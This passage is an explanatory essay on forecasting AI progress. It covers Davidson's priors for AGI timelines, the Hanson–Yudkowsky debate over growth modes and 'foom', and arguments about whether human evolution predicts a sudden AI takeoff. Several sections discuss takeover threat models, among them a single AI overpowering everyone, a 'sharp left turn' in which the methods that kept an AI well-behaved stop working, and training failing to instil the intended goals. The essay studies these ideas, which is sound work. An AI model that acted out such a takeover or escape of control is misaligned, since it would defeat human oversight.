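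Another participant replied that the difference is only one of degree, because even assuming that this year's shopping will resemble last year's is a judgment. That is true, but some judgments are much safer than others, and Yudkowsky's test helps tell them apart. A further objection was that most people pay too little attention to base rates, so a phrase that encourages them to look is worth keeping. This critic suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would at least remind people that there are others.

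### A worked example from 2021

An old forecast of AI shows how much a prediction can depend on the choice of past cases. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considered when researchers might develop AGI, meaning programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any person and at no greater cost. He asked what someone should believe if they knew little more than that researchers had been trying since 1956 without success. As Epoch AI explains, his basic model treats each year as one attempt with a constant but unknown chance of success.

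Davidson began with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If the sun has risen on all of the N days that someone has observed, the rule gives the chance that it will rise tomorrow as

(N + 1) / (N + 2)

Applied to AI's years of failure, the rule gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But it also implied that the researchers of 1956 had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 percent chance of succeeding within ten. Ambitious projects almost never succeed so quickly, so Davidson used a lower starting chance, p. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then

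1 / (1/p + n)

If p is 1/300, for example, 65 years of failure reduce the chance to 1/365. To find the chance of success within the next 16 years, one multiplies together the chances of failing in each year and subtracts the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

16 / (1/p + n + 15)

With p at 1/300 and n at 65, this is 16/380, or about 4 percent. Other starting chances give very different answers:

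| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2021, after 65 failures | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 1/115 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 1/365 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,065 | 1.5% |

The years of failure are the same in every row, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from the starting chance. Davidson estimated that chance from reference classes, the most relevant of which he thought was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which had taken a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading of this class gave a starting chance of 1/50, and a more conservative one gave 1/300, partly because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed.

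Another class consisted of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed that there had been two such transformations and concluded that the starting chance should be below 1/130. From a third class, famous mathematical conjectures, he got about 1/170. This class had the best data, but he considered it the least informative because solving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. He finally preferred a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, and he described all of his arguments for it as fairly weak.

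The estimate also depended on what counted as an attempt. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead of years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4 to 15 percent, because he expected computing power to grow quickly. His overall estimate was about 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

These figures are now out of date. Davidson deliberately left out any evidence of how close researchers were to AGI, and he listed this as a weakness of his approach. With a starting chance of 1/300, his formula counts 2021 to 2026 as six more failures and lowers the chance of AGI in the following year from 1/365 to 1/371. In those years, AI learned to do work that takes a skilled programmer a day and helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Davidson meant his estimate to be a starting point that people would adjust as such evidence came in, as one would adjust a guess about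 a woman's height after hearing about her son.

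## Does the history of economic growth supply a precedent for machine intelligence?

Davidson's reference classes were inventions and discoveries. Robin Hanson used much larger events, the few times when growth sped up enormously and stayed fast. He counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry among them, and thinks machine intelligence could cause another.

In late 2008 Hanson argued about this with Yudkowsky, who thought that an AI able to redesign itself would resemble none of them. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" means a takeoff so fast and local that one AI surpasses everything else within weeks or hours. Both expected machine intelligence to have enormous effects. They disagreed most about the chance that a single AI written by programmers would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning.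 Hanson put it below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

### From hunting to farming to industry

Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) begins with hunter-gatherers. Their population grew from roughly 10,000 human ancestors about 2 million years ago to about 4 million people when farming began. That is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 250,000 years. Population is a fair measure of the economy in this period because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence. The farming population then doubled about every 900 years, and world output now doubles about every 15 years.

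Hanson calls each of these long periods a growth mode. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred model, in the May 2000 version, has these doubling times:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speedup over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
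| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The top row tracks the size of the largest animal brains, which isn't an economy at all. The bottom row is much shorter than the 15 years that economists actually observed, because in this model industry had not yet fully taken over. Hanson let an old mode and a new one overlap by combining their outputs, x and y, with a standard formula from economics:

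C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The number a controls how abrupt the change is. If a is 1, the two outputs add up. If a is very large, total output switches at once to whichever output is larger, and if a is close to zero, the change takes a very long time. The best-fitting value was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson's explanation is that hunters and farmers competed for the same land, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied better farming technology.

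To extrapolate, Hanson assumed that the next mode would speed growth up by about as much as an earlier one had. The doubling time was 224,000 years for hunting and 909 years for farming, so farming grew about 246 times as fast. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, by 246 gives a doubling time of about 1.3 weeks for the next mode. The other two speedups in the table give 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Hanson thought that growth this fast would run into physical limits within a few decades at most.

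He estimated the date by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings. World output doubled about nine times under hunting and between seven and eight times under farming. Industry had already produced more than nine doublings by 2000, so by this count the next mode should have started in 1976 or 1996. Using the roughly sixteen doublings of brain size instead gives 2072. Counting only the doublings of the leading mode's own output gives 2067 based on hunting and 2075 based on farming.

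With dates this scattered, the method can show little more than that a change this century is plausible. Hanson was often careful about this. The abstract of the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. When IEEE Spectrum printed that he expected an upheaval more dramatic than the industrial revolution, he noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft had said "may."

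Hanson picked machine intelligence as the likely cause because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, while farming, mining and transport each account for only a few percent of the economy. Even a dramatic improvement in any one industry therefore can't raise the total much, but a cheap substitute for human labor could. Companies could build machine workers much faster than parents and schools can raise people, and the cost of computing falls much faster than the economy grows. This argument doesn't depend on hunter-gatherers and is a better reason to expect faster growth than the pattern in the table, but it doesn't yield a doubling time of two weeks.

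Most inventions do not change the growth rate, as Hanson's theory requires. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and semiconductors. Whether people expect AI to have a small or large effect on growth will depend on whether they class it with these inventions or with farming.

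### How firm are the numbers?

Hanson called his range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time "remarkably precise," but the precision comes from his choice of model. His sum of four exponential curves, which splits the rise of industry into two steps, fitted the past almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7. Under this model, if the next speedup matches one of the earlier ones, the new doubling time could be about 18 days, five weeks, one year or four years.

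Hanson checked both models by refitting them using only data up to 1900. The sum of four curves predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry to about 2060 instead of 2020. Its industrial doubling time was nearly the same as before, at 6.4 years, so he concluded that the model's growth rates were more reliable than its dates.

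Growth since then has been slower than his preferred model implies. In that model, industry and the older economy contribute equally in 2020, so the overall growth rate is the average of their two rates, which implies a doubling time of about 13 years. But world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). Two slow decades can't refute a model that covers two million years, but the whole extrapolation starts from the 6.3 years in the table. Starting from 19 years gives a new doubling time of four to seven weeks, which would still be astonishing. The IEEE Spectrum article also makes the new doubling time too short. It starts from 15 years and applies speedups of 60 to 250 times, which gives three weeks to three months, but it reports "a week to a month."

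A more serious challenge is that there may have been no separate modes. Roodman fits the same kind of history with a single accelerating process. Leaving out depreciation and random shocks, it is

growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, for example because more people have more ideas and everyone can use them. Roodman's estimate for B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. On a graph of this process, the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like gentle bumps on one long curve.

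A curve like this reaches infinity in a finite time, and Roodman's median date is 2047. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could grow enormously or collapse, though he doesn't believe that output can be infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population that reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. According to Hanson, such forecasts soon became infamous as warnings against taking a model too literally.

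Hanson had tried a simple accelerating curve and rejected it, because its average error was 10 percent and it went to infinity in 2004. Roodman's model allows for random shocks, so Hanson's test doesn't rule it out. One participant in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that researchers, Hanson included, rarely measure systematically how well such models fit.

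Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that two models of past growth, separate modes and smooth acceleration, both imply that growth will speed up this century. The choice between them matters more for the argument from precedent, because a smooth curve contains no sudden events to use as precedents. A commenter on *Phase transitions and AGI* accepts that farming was probably a distinct break, but notes that European incomes rose substantially in the centuries before the industrial revolution. If industry just continued a long acceleration, farming is the only clear jump between economies that Hanson has left.

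Hanson has looked for support in archaeology. His model treats the whole hunting era as one steady mode, which is inconsistent with the revolution in human behavior that many researchers placed about 50,000 years ago. Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model* cites finds that count against such a revolution. Hunters in South Africa made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan contained objects typical of much later sites. But we would also expect gradual change if growth had accelerated smoothly all along, so the finds don't favor Hanson's model over Roodman's.

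In *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, Holtz asks how anyone can infer a series from "just two particular transitions in all of human history." Ege Erdil, another forecaster, replies that nobody can assume today's growth rate will last forever either, and that any forecast needs some model. Erdil is right that steady growth is also an assumption. The two transitions show that growth rates sometimes change by a factor of a hundred, but not how large the next change will be.

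### What belongs in the same class?

Yudkowsky thought that a self-improving AI had different causes from farming and industry, and that Hanson was grouping them by a surface resemblance. He would have objected even if Hanson had found twenty transitions.

Hanson answered in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" with the example of a hammer, whose relevant features depend on whether someone wants to pack it or hang it on a wall. He thought economists had learned which details matter for the growth of large systems, and that humans, farming and industry were alike in those details.

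In "Whence Your Abstractions?", Yudkowsky asked how people find the right details. Hanson had said that the cost of carrying a tool depends on its volume and weight. A thin pin ten feet long has little of either but is still a nuisance to carry. People see this when they imagine fitting it into a toolkit, so they are relying on an understanding of causes. Yudkowsky also noted that Hanson judged the hammer in his examples by its own features, whereas the forecast about AI was based on grouping AI with farming and drawing conclusions from the group. He therefore thought the choice of group had already largely determined the forecast.

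Hanson replied that his categories weren't an arbitrary list of events, because thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely developed his by himself. That testing is an advantage, but those researchers were studying economies run by people who think at human speed, and even well-tested categories can fail in new situations. Yudkowsky's categories have the same weakness. One reader remarked that his "optimization process" is as broad as Hanson's "singularity," since it covers natural selection, brains and future AI.

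They also disagreed about Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools, then using those tools to build still better ones. His team's 1968 demonstration included video conferencing and an early form of the web's linked pages. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson took this as a warning about any small group that hopes to improve itself past everyone else, because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

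Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting." A computer mouse helps an engineer work but doesn't give her a better brain, whereas an AI could improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. Engelbart's tools apparently didn't make his team much faster even at building tools, so his case is weak evidence about what happens when each improvement greatly speeds up the next. It does show that a plan for self-improvement can be sound in outline and still produce too little feedback to matter.

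### The skeptic who had seen only evolution

In *Surprised by Brains*, a skeptic who has watched natural selection for billions of years expects little from the first humans. The historical record supports him. So far these hominids have made hand axes, which can't compare with a dividing cell. He doesn't see how they could make anything complicated without ribosomes, which cells use to build proteins. He also argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of their genes with hominids, so they should be 95 percent as good at trading ideas.

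The skeptic's inferences are reasonable given what he has seen, but they lead him to badly wrong conclusions. The believer turns out to be right, but he can't explain how brains will manage without ribosomes. When asked, he can only say that they'll think of a way, and the skeptic accuses him of treating brains as "magic fairy dust."

A reader asked how Yudkowsky's parable differed from the surface analogies he criticized in others. Yudkowsky admitted that it didn't, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would have just ended. He added that the arrival of AI won't be like the arrival of human intelligence, and that he had picked the comparison using knowledge it doesn't contain. The parable shows how absurd intelligence would have sounded beforehand, but one could write the same dialogue about a believer in perpetual motion, and in that case the skeptic would be right.

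Hanson replied that who gains from a breakthrough depends on whether others can copy it. Useful genes rarely cross from one species to another, so when early humans acquired a better brain, chimpanzees couldn't copy it. The improvement could spread only as humans multiplied and displaced others. Ideas spread more easily because people imitate and talk to each other, and this limits how far ahead the first group to have an idea can get.

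Overcoming Bias' *Outside View of Singularity* applies this to the industrial revolution. Britain started it but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more relative to the rest of the world. Hanson thinks the advantage of going first has shrunk with each transition, as people have become better at sharing information and more dependent on each other. He therefore expected the next transition to produce only moderate inequality, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

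Yudkowsky answered that a person can't install a better algorithm for the cortex or faster neurons, even if an AI offers them for sale. Hanson then asked why AIs wouldn't copy improvements from one another, and why they would choose war over trade. Both points can be true. If ideas spread freely among AIs but people can't use them, no single AI will dominate the others, but people could still fall behind all of them, as chimpanzees fell behind humans.

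Ideas may also spread to rivals less easily than they used to. A commenter on Hanson's post noted that farming and industrial techniques were easy to reverse-engineer, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers.

### A few data points against a causal story

Hanson later restated his argument as a base rate in *Foom Debate, Again*. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the past few million years, but overall growth has become suddenly and lastingly much faster only three times. The ability of AIs to redesign their own minds would be one more factor, so it probably won't cause a fourth speedup by itself. He offered this as a "useful if weak" starting estimate and didn't claim to have found a hidden law of history.

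This is more careful than the extrapolation to 1.3 weeks, but the base rate depends on how one counts factors, and nobody has a list. People also picked self-redesign from the dozens of factors because they had a reason to think its effects would build on themselves, not at random. In 2008 Hanson himself gave a 25% to 50% chance that the series of growth modes wouldn't continue roughly as before.

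Yudkowsky explained his reason with the example of a laborer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the laborer moves at a constant speed, a graph of the wheelbarrow's position over time is a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the graph is an exponential curve. Yudkowsky thought that people had so far improved science and technology with brains that stayed much the same, and that an AI improving itself would bend the curve of progress in a similar way. Progress would then either stay flat or shoot upward, depending on whether the feedback passed some threshold.

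He didn't say where the threshold was, and his theory is consistent with both outcomes. He had even fewer precedents than Hanson, mainly the start of natural selection and the arrival of humans. Under his causal account, forecasters should look at how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, but he had almost no measurements of this.

Economists can study that question with their own tools. In Roodman's equation, the accelerating wheelbarrow is the case where B equals zero, and growth explodes only if B is positive. For AI research, B would depend on whether better AI speeds up discovery faster than discoveries become harder to find. The podcast episode *Will AI transform economic growth?* describes a January 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek in which advances in software, hardware and technology as a whole reinforce each other. In the model,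 automating research helps offset the diminishing returns that have stopped such feedback loops in the past.

This approach seems more promising than Hanson's or Yudkowsky's original one. It uses the growth theory that Hanson trusted to study the feedback that Yudkowsky considered new. Researchers can use data from AI companies to check how strong each feedback loop is, without deciding whether brains belong in the same class as factories.

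### How their other predictions turned out

The economy doesn't double every few weeks, and no single AI has overpowered everyone else. Neither man thought these things had to happen by now, so their main dispute is still open. A reader who scored their smaller predictions in 2023 judged that Hanson had done slightly better, but other readers disputed several of the scores.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Result so far |
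|---|---|---|---|
| Will computer copies of human brains arrive before AI designed by programmers? | Probably | Probably not | AI is far ahead |
| Is Cyc, a huge hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yes | No | Other methods have far surpassed it |
| Will AI designs converge, so that improvements spread between projects? | Yes | Unlikely | They largely have |
| Does AI need the knowledge that people have accumulated? | Very much | Much less | Mixed |
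| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Yes | Less than on algorithms | Yes |

Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. He was also right about brain copies, although neither he nor Hanson was confident about the timing. Hanson was right that AI projects would come to resemble each other, as most new technologies do once people find out what works. Most leading systems now use the same basic type of neural network, so an improvement that one group publishes often helps the rest. Some readers gave Yudkowsky partial credit here because developers still usually train a new model from scratch rather than merge the contents of old ones.

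The evidence is mixed on whether AI needs to learn from human knowledge. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became better than any person at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky considered this a victory for his view. But later language models learned from a large share of everything people have written.

The most important result in the table is the role of computing power. During the debate, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. Hanson thought that AI mostly advances when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods on a larger scale. The next decade fit Hanson's view much better. In 2012 the image-recognition program AlexNet beat its rivals largely because its creators used graphics chips to train a bigger network than they otherwise could have. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts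 by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train models has doubled every six months. At that rate it grows about a million-fold in ten years.

Someone who relied on Yudkowsky's view in 2008 would have been surprised by almost everything that followed, though he may have been describing what a perfect algorithm that researchers haven't found could do. Algorithms still matter. According to *AI in 2025*, several of that year's largest training runs produced models worse than apparently smaller ones that had better follow-up training. It attributes the retreat from giant models mainly to the cost of running them and a lack of suitable hardware, so the retreat isn't evidence that extra computing power has stopped helping.

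Yudkowsky later wrote that he was unpleasantly surprised by how simple a general system could be and how quickly it improved with more computing power. He counts the simplicity in his favor, since he thinks Hanson expected many specialized systems. He also acknowledged that he hadn't foreseen AI improving so much without redesigning itself.

The need for so much computing power makes a takeover from a basement less likely, because a project that fills data centers is expensive and hard to hide. It doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff at a company that already owns the data centers. Hanson's successful prediction that designs would converge is a reason to trust economists about how innovations spread, but none of these predictions tested whether we can use the speedups from farming and industry to predict how fast the next one will be.

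## Does the rise of humans from apes show how fast AI will advance?

The rise of humans from apes looks like a closer precedent for AI than farming or industry, because it produced a new and more capable mind. Farming and industry transformed human life with the brains people already had. The human and chimpanzee lineages split only a few million years ago, and a human brain still has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's, with about three times as many neurons. Yet people have landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees, as Yudkowsky has pointed out, have not made even a tenth of the progress needed to get there.

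Some researchers infer that AI could follow a similar path. Its abilities would improve gradually until another modest change took it past some threshold, and it would then quickly become far more capable than people.

### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed this inference in a 2018 essay that *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly ever favored their ancestors for being good at it. Once selection began to favor the relevant skills, those skills could improve quickly. Similarly, if a breeder who has always selected dogs for speed starts selecting for sense of smell, the dogs' sense of smell may improve abruptly simply because the breeder's goal has changed.

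Selection also doesn't favor traits for their future benefits. An ape that teaches its neighbors a useful trick helps the group but gains little itself. Selection may therefore not have favored simple changes that would eventually have made the ape's descendants far more powerful. AI companies want useful products from the start, so Christiano expects them to find such changes along the way and AI's usefulness to rise fairly smoothly.

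People can also make up for what an AI lacks, so an AI can be valuable long before it can do a whole job. A program that drafts contracts but misses some errors is still useful if a lawyer checks its work, whereas an animal that can find food but can't notice predators soon dies.

A smooth takeoff could still be very fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output must grow about 19 percent a year to double in four years, while its most recent doubling took 19 years.

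Christiano added that the human leap is weaker evidence that intelligence naturally comes in leaps if a change in the direction of selection could easily have caused it instead. Suppose someone gives the view that intelligence comes in leaps a 20 percent chance, and thinks it would have made the human leap certain. If she thinks a change in selection had a 50 percent chance of producing the leap even if the view is wrong, the leap doubles her odds on the view from 1:4 to 1:2, and her 20 percent becomes 33 percent. If she gives Christiano's explanation only a 10 percent chance, her 20 percent becomes 71 percent.

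### Small steps and steep ground

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this reply in an online exchange. Yudkowsky agreed that selection had not aimed at general intelligence, but he thought this made the result more informative. Selection had shaped human brains for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power plants. He argued that selection works by adding genes and can't have added very many in so short a time, so some fairly small change to an ape's brain must open up a huge range of new abilities at once.

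He also rejected the idea that an almost-finished technology should have almost the same effects as the finished one. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful airplane, but those prototypes didn't simply fly 80 percent slower. He also could not think of a company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon did and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon.

These examples show that a small improvement can have a large effect, but not how often that happens. Yudkowsky chose them because they are striking, and many products have improved slightly and sold only slightly better. He also conceded that the path should look somewhat different when developers deliberately aim for generality. AI models have since become useful to businesses while lacking some ordinary human abilities, as Christiano would expect. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who allowed that systems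 with broad but shallow ability might come first.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives a more general version of the argument from small steps. A hiker in thick fog can infer that the ground is steep if a few short steps take her much higher. Evolution also moves in short steps, because children resemble their parents, so a sudden gain in intelligence suggests that small changes to a mind can sometimes make it much more intelligent. AI developers who deliberately seek intelligence would be more likely to find such changes than a process that selected for something else.

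A reader replied that the hiker may have spent most of the day wandering across level ground and only recently turned uphill. The hill could then be a steady slope, even though a graph of her height against time would bend sharply. Unless we know when selection began to favor intelligence, and how strongly, we can't tell whether she reached a cliff or just changed direction. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* therefore treats the human case as only weak evidence for a leap.

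### Could developers miss something simple?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, thought Christiano's reply depended on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture, which he gave a 50 percent chance. The second is that developers will keep finding and pursuing all the simple, powerful changes to their AIs, which he gave a 30 percent chance. If the two claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15 percent, though Ngo stressed that his numbers were very rough.

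On the first claim, Ngo noted that chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills but lack most of what culture needs, such as language and teaching. He considered three explanations for why they never acquired it:

| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Chance that this is the main reason | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It isn't very useful without other skills | 40% | Usefulness could jump once those skills are in place |
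| It would be useful, but selection doesn't favor it directly | 45% | Developers could avoid the delay by aiming for it |
| It is too complex to acquire without other skills | 15% | New abilities could come quickly once AI has those skills |

Only the middle explanation clearly supports Christiano. It is plausible because language is useless without a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. But apes help each other in other ways, often starting with relatives, so Ngo wondered why language couldn't have begun the same way.

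Research on copying illustrates the first explanation. Suppose each person who learns a skill from someone else copies it correctly with probability *p*. On average, the first failure comes at attempt number

1 / (1 − p)

A skill copied with 90 percent accuracy is lost at about the tenth attempt, with 95 percent at about the twentieth, and with 99 percent at about the hundredth. Steady improvement in copying therefore produces accelerating gains in how long skills last and how much people can build on them. This could happen even if selection had favored culture all along, and it could also happen to an AI whose developers were aiming directly for usefulness.

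Ngo's doubts about the second claim come from the history of science. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a critical book about them, *Perceptrons*. He also suspected that no one studying chimpanzees, without ever having seen culture, would have predicted how much they could gain from it.

Christiano could answer that late discoveries in other technologies have rarely caused sudden jumps. But Ngo thought that cheap computing power could make AI an exception. Suppose a new method triples what a company gets from its computers. The method adds as much as two more computers would if the company has one when researchers discover it, and as much as two thousand more if it has a thousand. So the longer researchers overlook the method as computing power grows, the larger the jump. But if new ideas mostly replace computing power instead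 of multiplying its effects, growth in computing power would smooth progress out. Ngo leaned toward the view that new ideas multiply the effects of computing power in modern AI, but he was very uncertain.

Developers also can't select for usefulness directly, so they select for something they can measure, such as test scores, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. An important ability could therefore arise as a side effect, much as it did in evolution. This weakens Christiano's contrast but doesn't remove it. Evolution had no mechanism for detecting and correcting a failure to select for technological ability, whereas a company can change its tests when a model scores well on them but fails its customers.

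Ngo ended up calling Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing, and he moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff.

### Learning that dies with the learner

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the rise of humans gives no evidence of a coming leap in AI abilities. He was responding to Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who uses "sharp left turn" for a moment when an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that had kept it well-behaved stop working.

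Pope argues that before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one small adjustment to the species' genes. Culture let people pass on some of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, the next generation has 120,000 adjustments to build on, compared with the one from selection.

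AI companies don't waste learning on anything like this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model and then keep the result. They usually train the next model from scratch, but if each model uses ten times as much computing power as the last, all the earlier models together used about 11 percent as much as the newest one. Reusing all of that work would save a modest amount of computing power, so a simple fix for this waste couldn't produce a billion-fold gain.

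Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because the "insane space clowns" in charge use landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing about their own cars from its crash records. Pope thinks the way evolution worked made a human leap almost certain, whether or not intelligence naturally comes in leaps. By Christiano's point about probability, someone who accepts this shouldn't change her 20 percent.

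He doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AIs might speed up AI research or improve the data they learn from. But he wants people to base their predictions about the effects of those processes on what they know about AI, not on the rise of humans from apes.

### Did culture remove the bottleneck?

One objection is that animals also pass on some of what they learn. Many young animals copy their parents, and monkeys have brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. If passing on learning was enough to cause a leap, it is odd that other species didn't make one too.

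Pope answered that, unlike human culture, what animals pass on doesn't keep growing from one generation to the next. He added that the human leap might have depended on many other conditions, but that as long as it also required a huge reserve of wasted learning, AI won't repeat it in the same way.

This reply is sound if the reserve was necessary, but critics think nobody understands the human leap well enough to be sure. Early humans may have needed fire, larger groups or a social arms race to outwit one another. Or the spread of ideas may have crossed a threshold, as an infection does when it becomes an epidemic. A trick dies out if each person who knows it passes it on to 0.95 others on average, but it spreads if that number rises to 1.05. A small change could then have had a large effect even without much waste beforehand, and something similar might happen among AIs.

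AI may also share more of the bottleneck than Pope allows. One critic suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then testing it on the same thing in a new conversation. The explanation didn't carry over, whereas a person would usually remember it. A company can train its next model on such conversations, so less is lost than when a person dies, but much of what a model works out during use may still be lost.

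Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, developed a related answer in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He thinks progress requires people to produce and share ideas, pick out the good ones, and keep building on them. Language models were already excellent at absorbing ideas, but he thought they were much weaker at the rest. A group of mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics. They don't need a computer to check their proofs, because they have a sense of which ideas fit together, and that sense improves with practice. An AI that could do the same in any subject might advance far beyond what people already know.

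Byrnes noted that AI could already improve at mathematics with the help of programs that check proofs, but that no such program exists for military strategy or running a business. Computers checked many of AI's mathematical results in 2026, so those results don't settle whether AI can improve without such programs. If AI does gain that ability, progress could speed up for a reason that Pope's calculation leaves out. Byrnes guessed that the ability would arrive more gradually than in a single training run, perhaps over a couple of years.

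### Searching for a mind, having one and using it

These writers often seem to disagree about one analogy when they are comparing different things. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes draws a useful distinction between a search and what it finds. When researchers train a program to play Pac-Man, the search is a learning procedure that repeatedly edits the program until it plays well, and the trained program is what it finds. In the same way, natural selection searched for designs and found the human brain. What people then did with their brains, such as farming and flying to the Moon, is separate from both the search and the brain it found.

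| Writer | In the human past | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A small change in brains and its large effects on the world | A small change in an AI's design and its effects on the world |
| Christiano | What natural selection favored | What developers select for |
| Pope | What brains learned, and how much of it survived death | What training produces, and how much of it companies keep |
| Byrnes | Genes, which set up a brain that learns | Code, which sets up a program that learns |

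In the last row, training an AI corresponds to one person growing up, and the engineers who write the code take the place of evolution. Byrnes preferred this comparison because people have always designed learning procedures themselves. They designed the airplane instead of breeding generations of flying machines, and he saw no reason to expect them to discover a new kind of learner by blind search. Trial and error works well for a program that is complicated but quick to run, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs, but badly for a learning procedure that takes weeks to test.

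If Byrnes is right, the few million years between apes and humans correspond to decades of work by engineers rather than to a training run. We then can't infer the speed of AI progress from the speed of human evolution, because engineers can understand a design and change many parts of it at once. In the 100,000 years since then, human brains barely changed, but human abilities grew enormously. In his comparison, this period corresponds to AIs working and learning on their own after their developers finish the code. This part is more troubling, since it suggests that an AI's abilities could grow a great deal without anyone improving its design.

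The argument in Yudkowsky's row depends least on how the search works. Even if engineers replace evolution, the human case still shows that a slightly different design can have vastly greater effects. But the minds being compared had millions of years to spread and accumulate culture, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly those effects would follow.

### An analogy from people who distrust analogies

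Ironically, Yudkowsky relies on this comparison despite objecting to Hanson's. He defends this by saying that he uses it only to show what is possible. Anyone who doubts that a small change in design can produce a very general mind has to explain why it happened to an ape. Byrnes, who thinks evolution is generally a poor guide to AI, accepts this use. Similarly, birds prove that something heavier than air can fly, but they don't help predict when people will build airplanes or how fast the airplanes will go.

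Yudkowsky sometimes claims more than this. In a 2013 report reprinted in the debate book by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he tried to work out what the history of brains implies about the returns to improving a mind. He told Christiano that this history puts a lower limit on how much ability a given improvement can yield. One lineage of apes can't establish such a general claim about how minds work. The same brain might have had much smaller effects in an animal without hands, for example.

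Yudkowsky's complaint about Christiano is also somewhat persuasive. Showing that evolution differed from AI development removes a reason to expect a leap, but it doesn't give a reason to expect smooth progress. Christiano expects smooth progress by default because most technologies have improved smoothly, so he also relies on past cases that may not resemble AI.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

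The comparison with evolution is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. They use it to argue both that intelligence is powerful and that training a mind toward a goal doesn't make it want that goal. Natural selection favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food and had children, but their descendants use birth control and calorie-free sweeteners.

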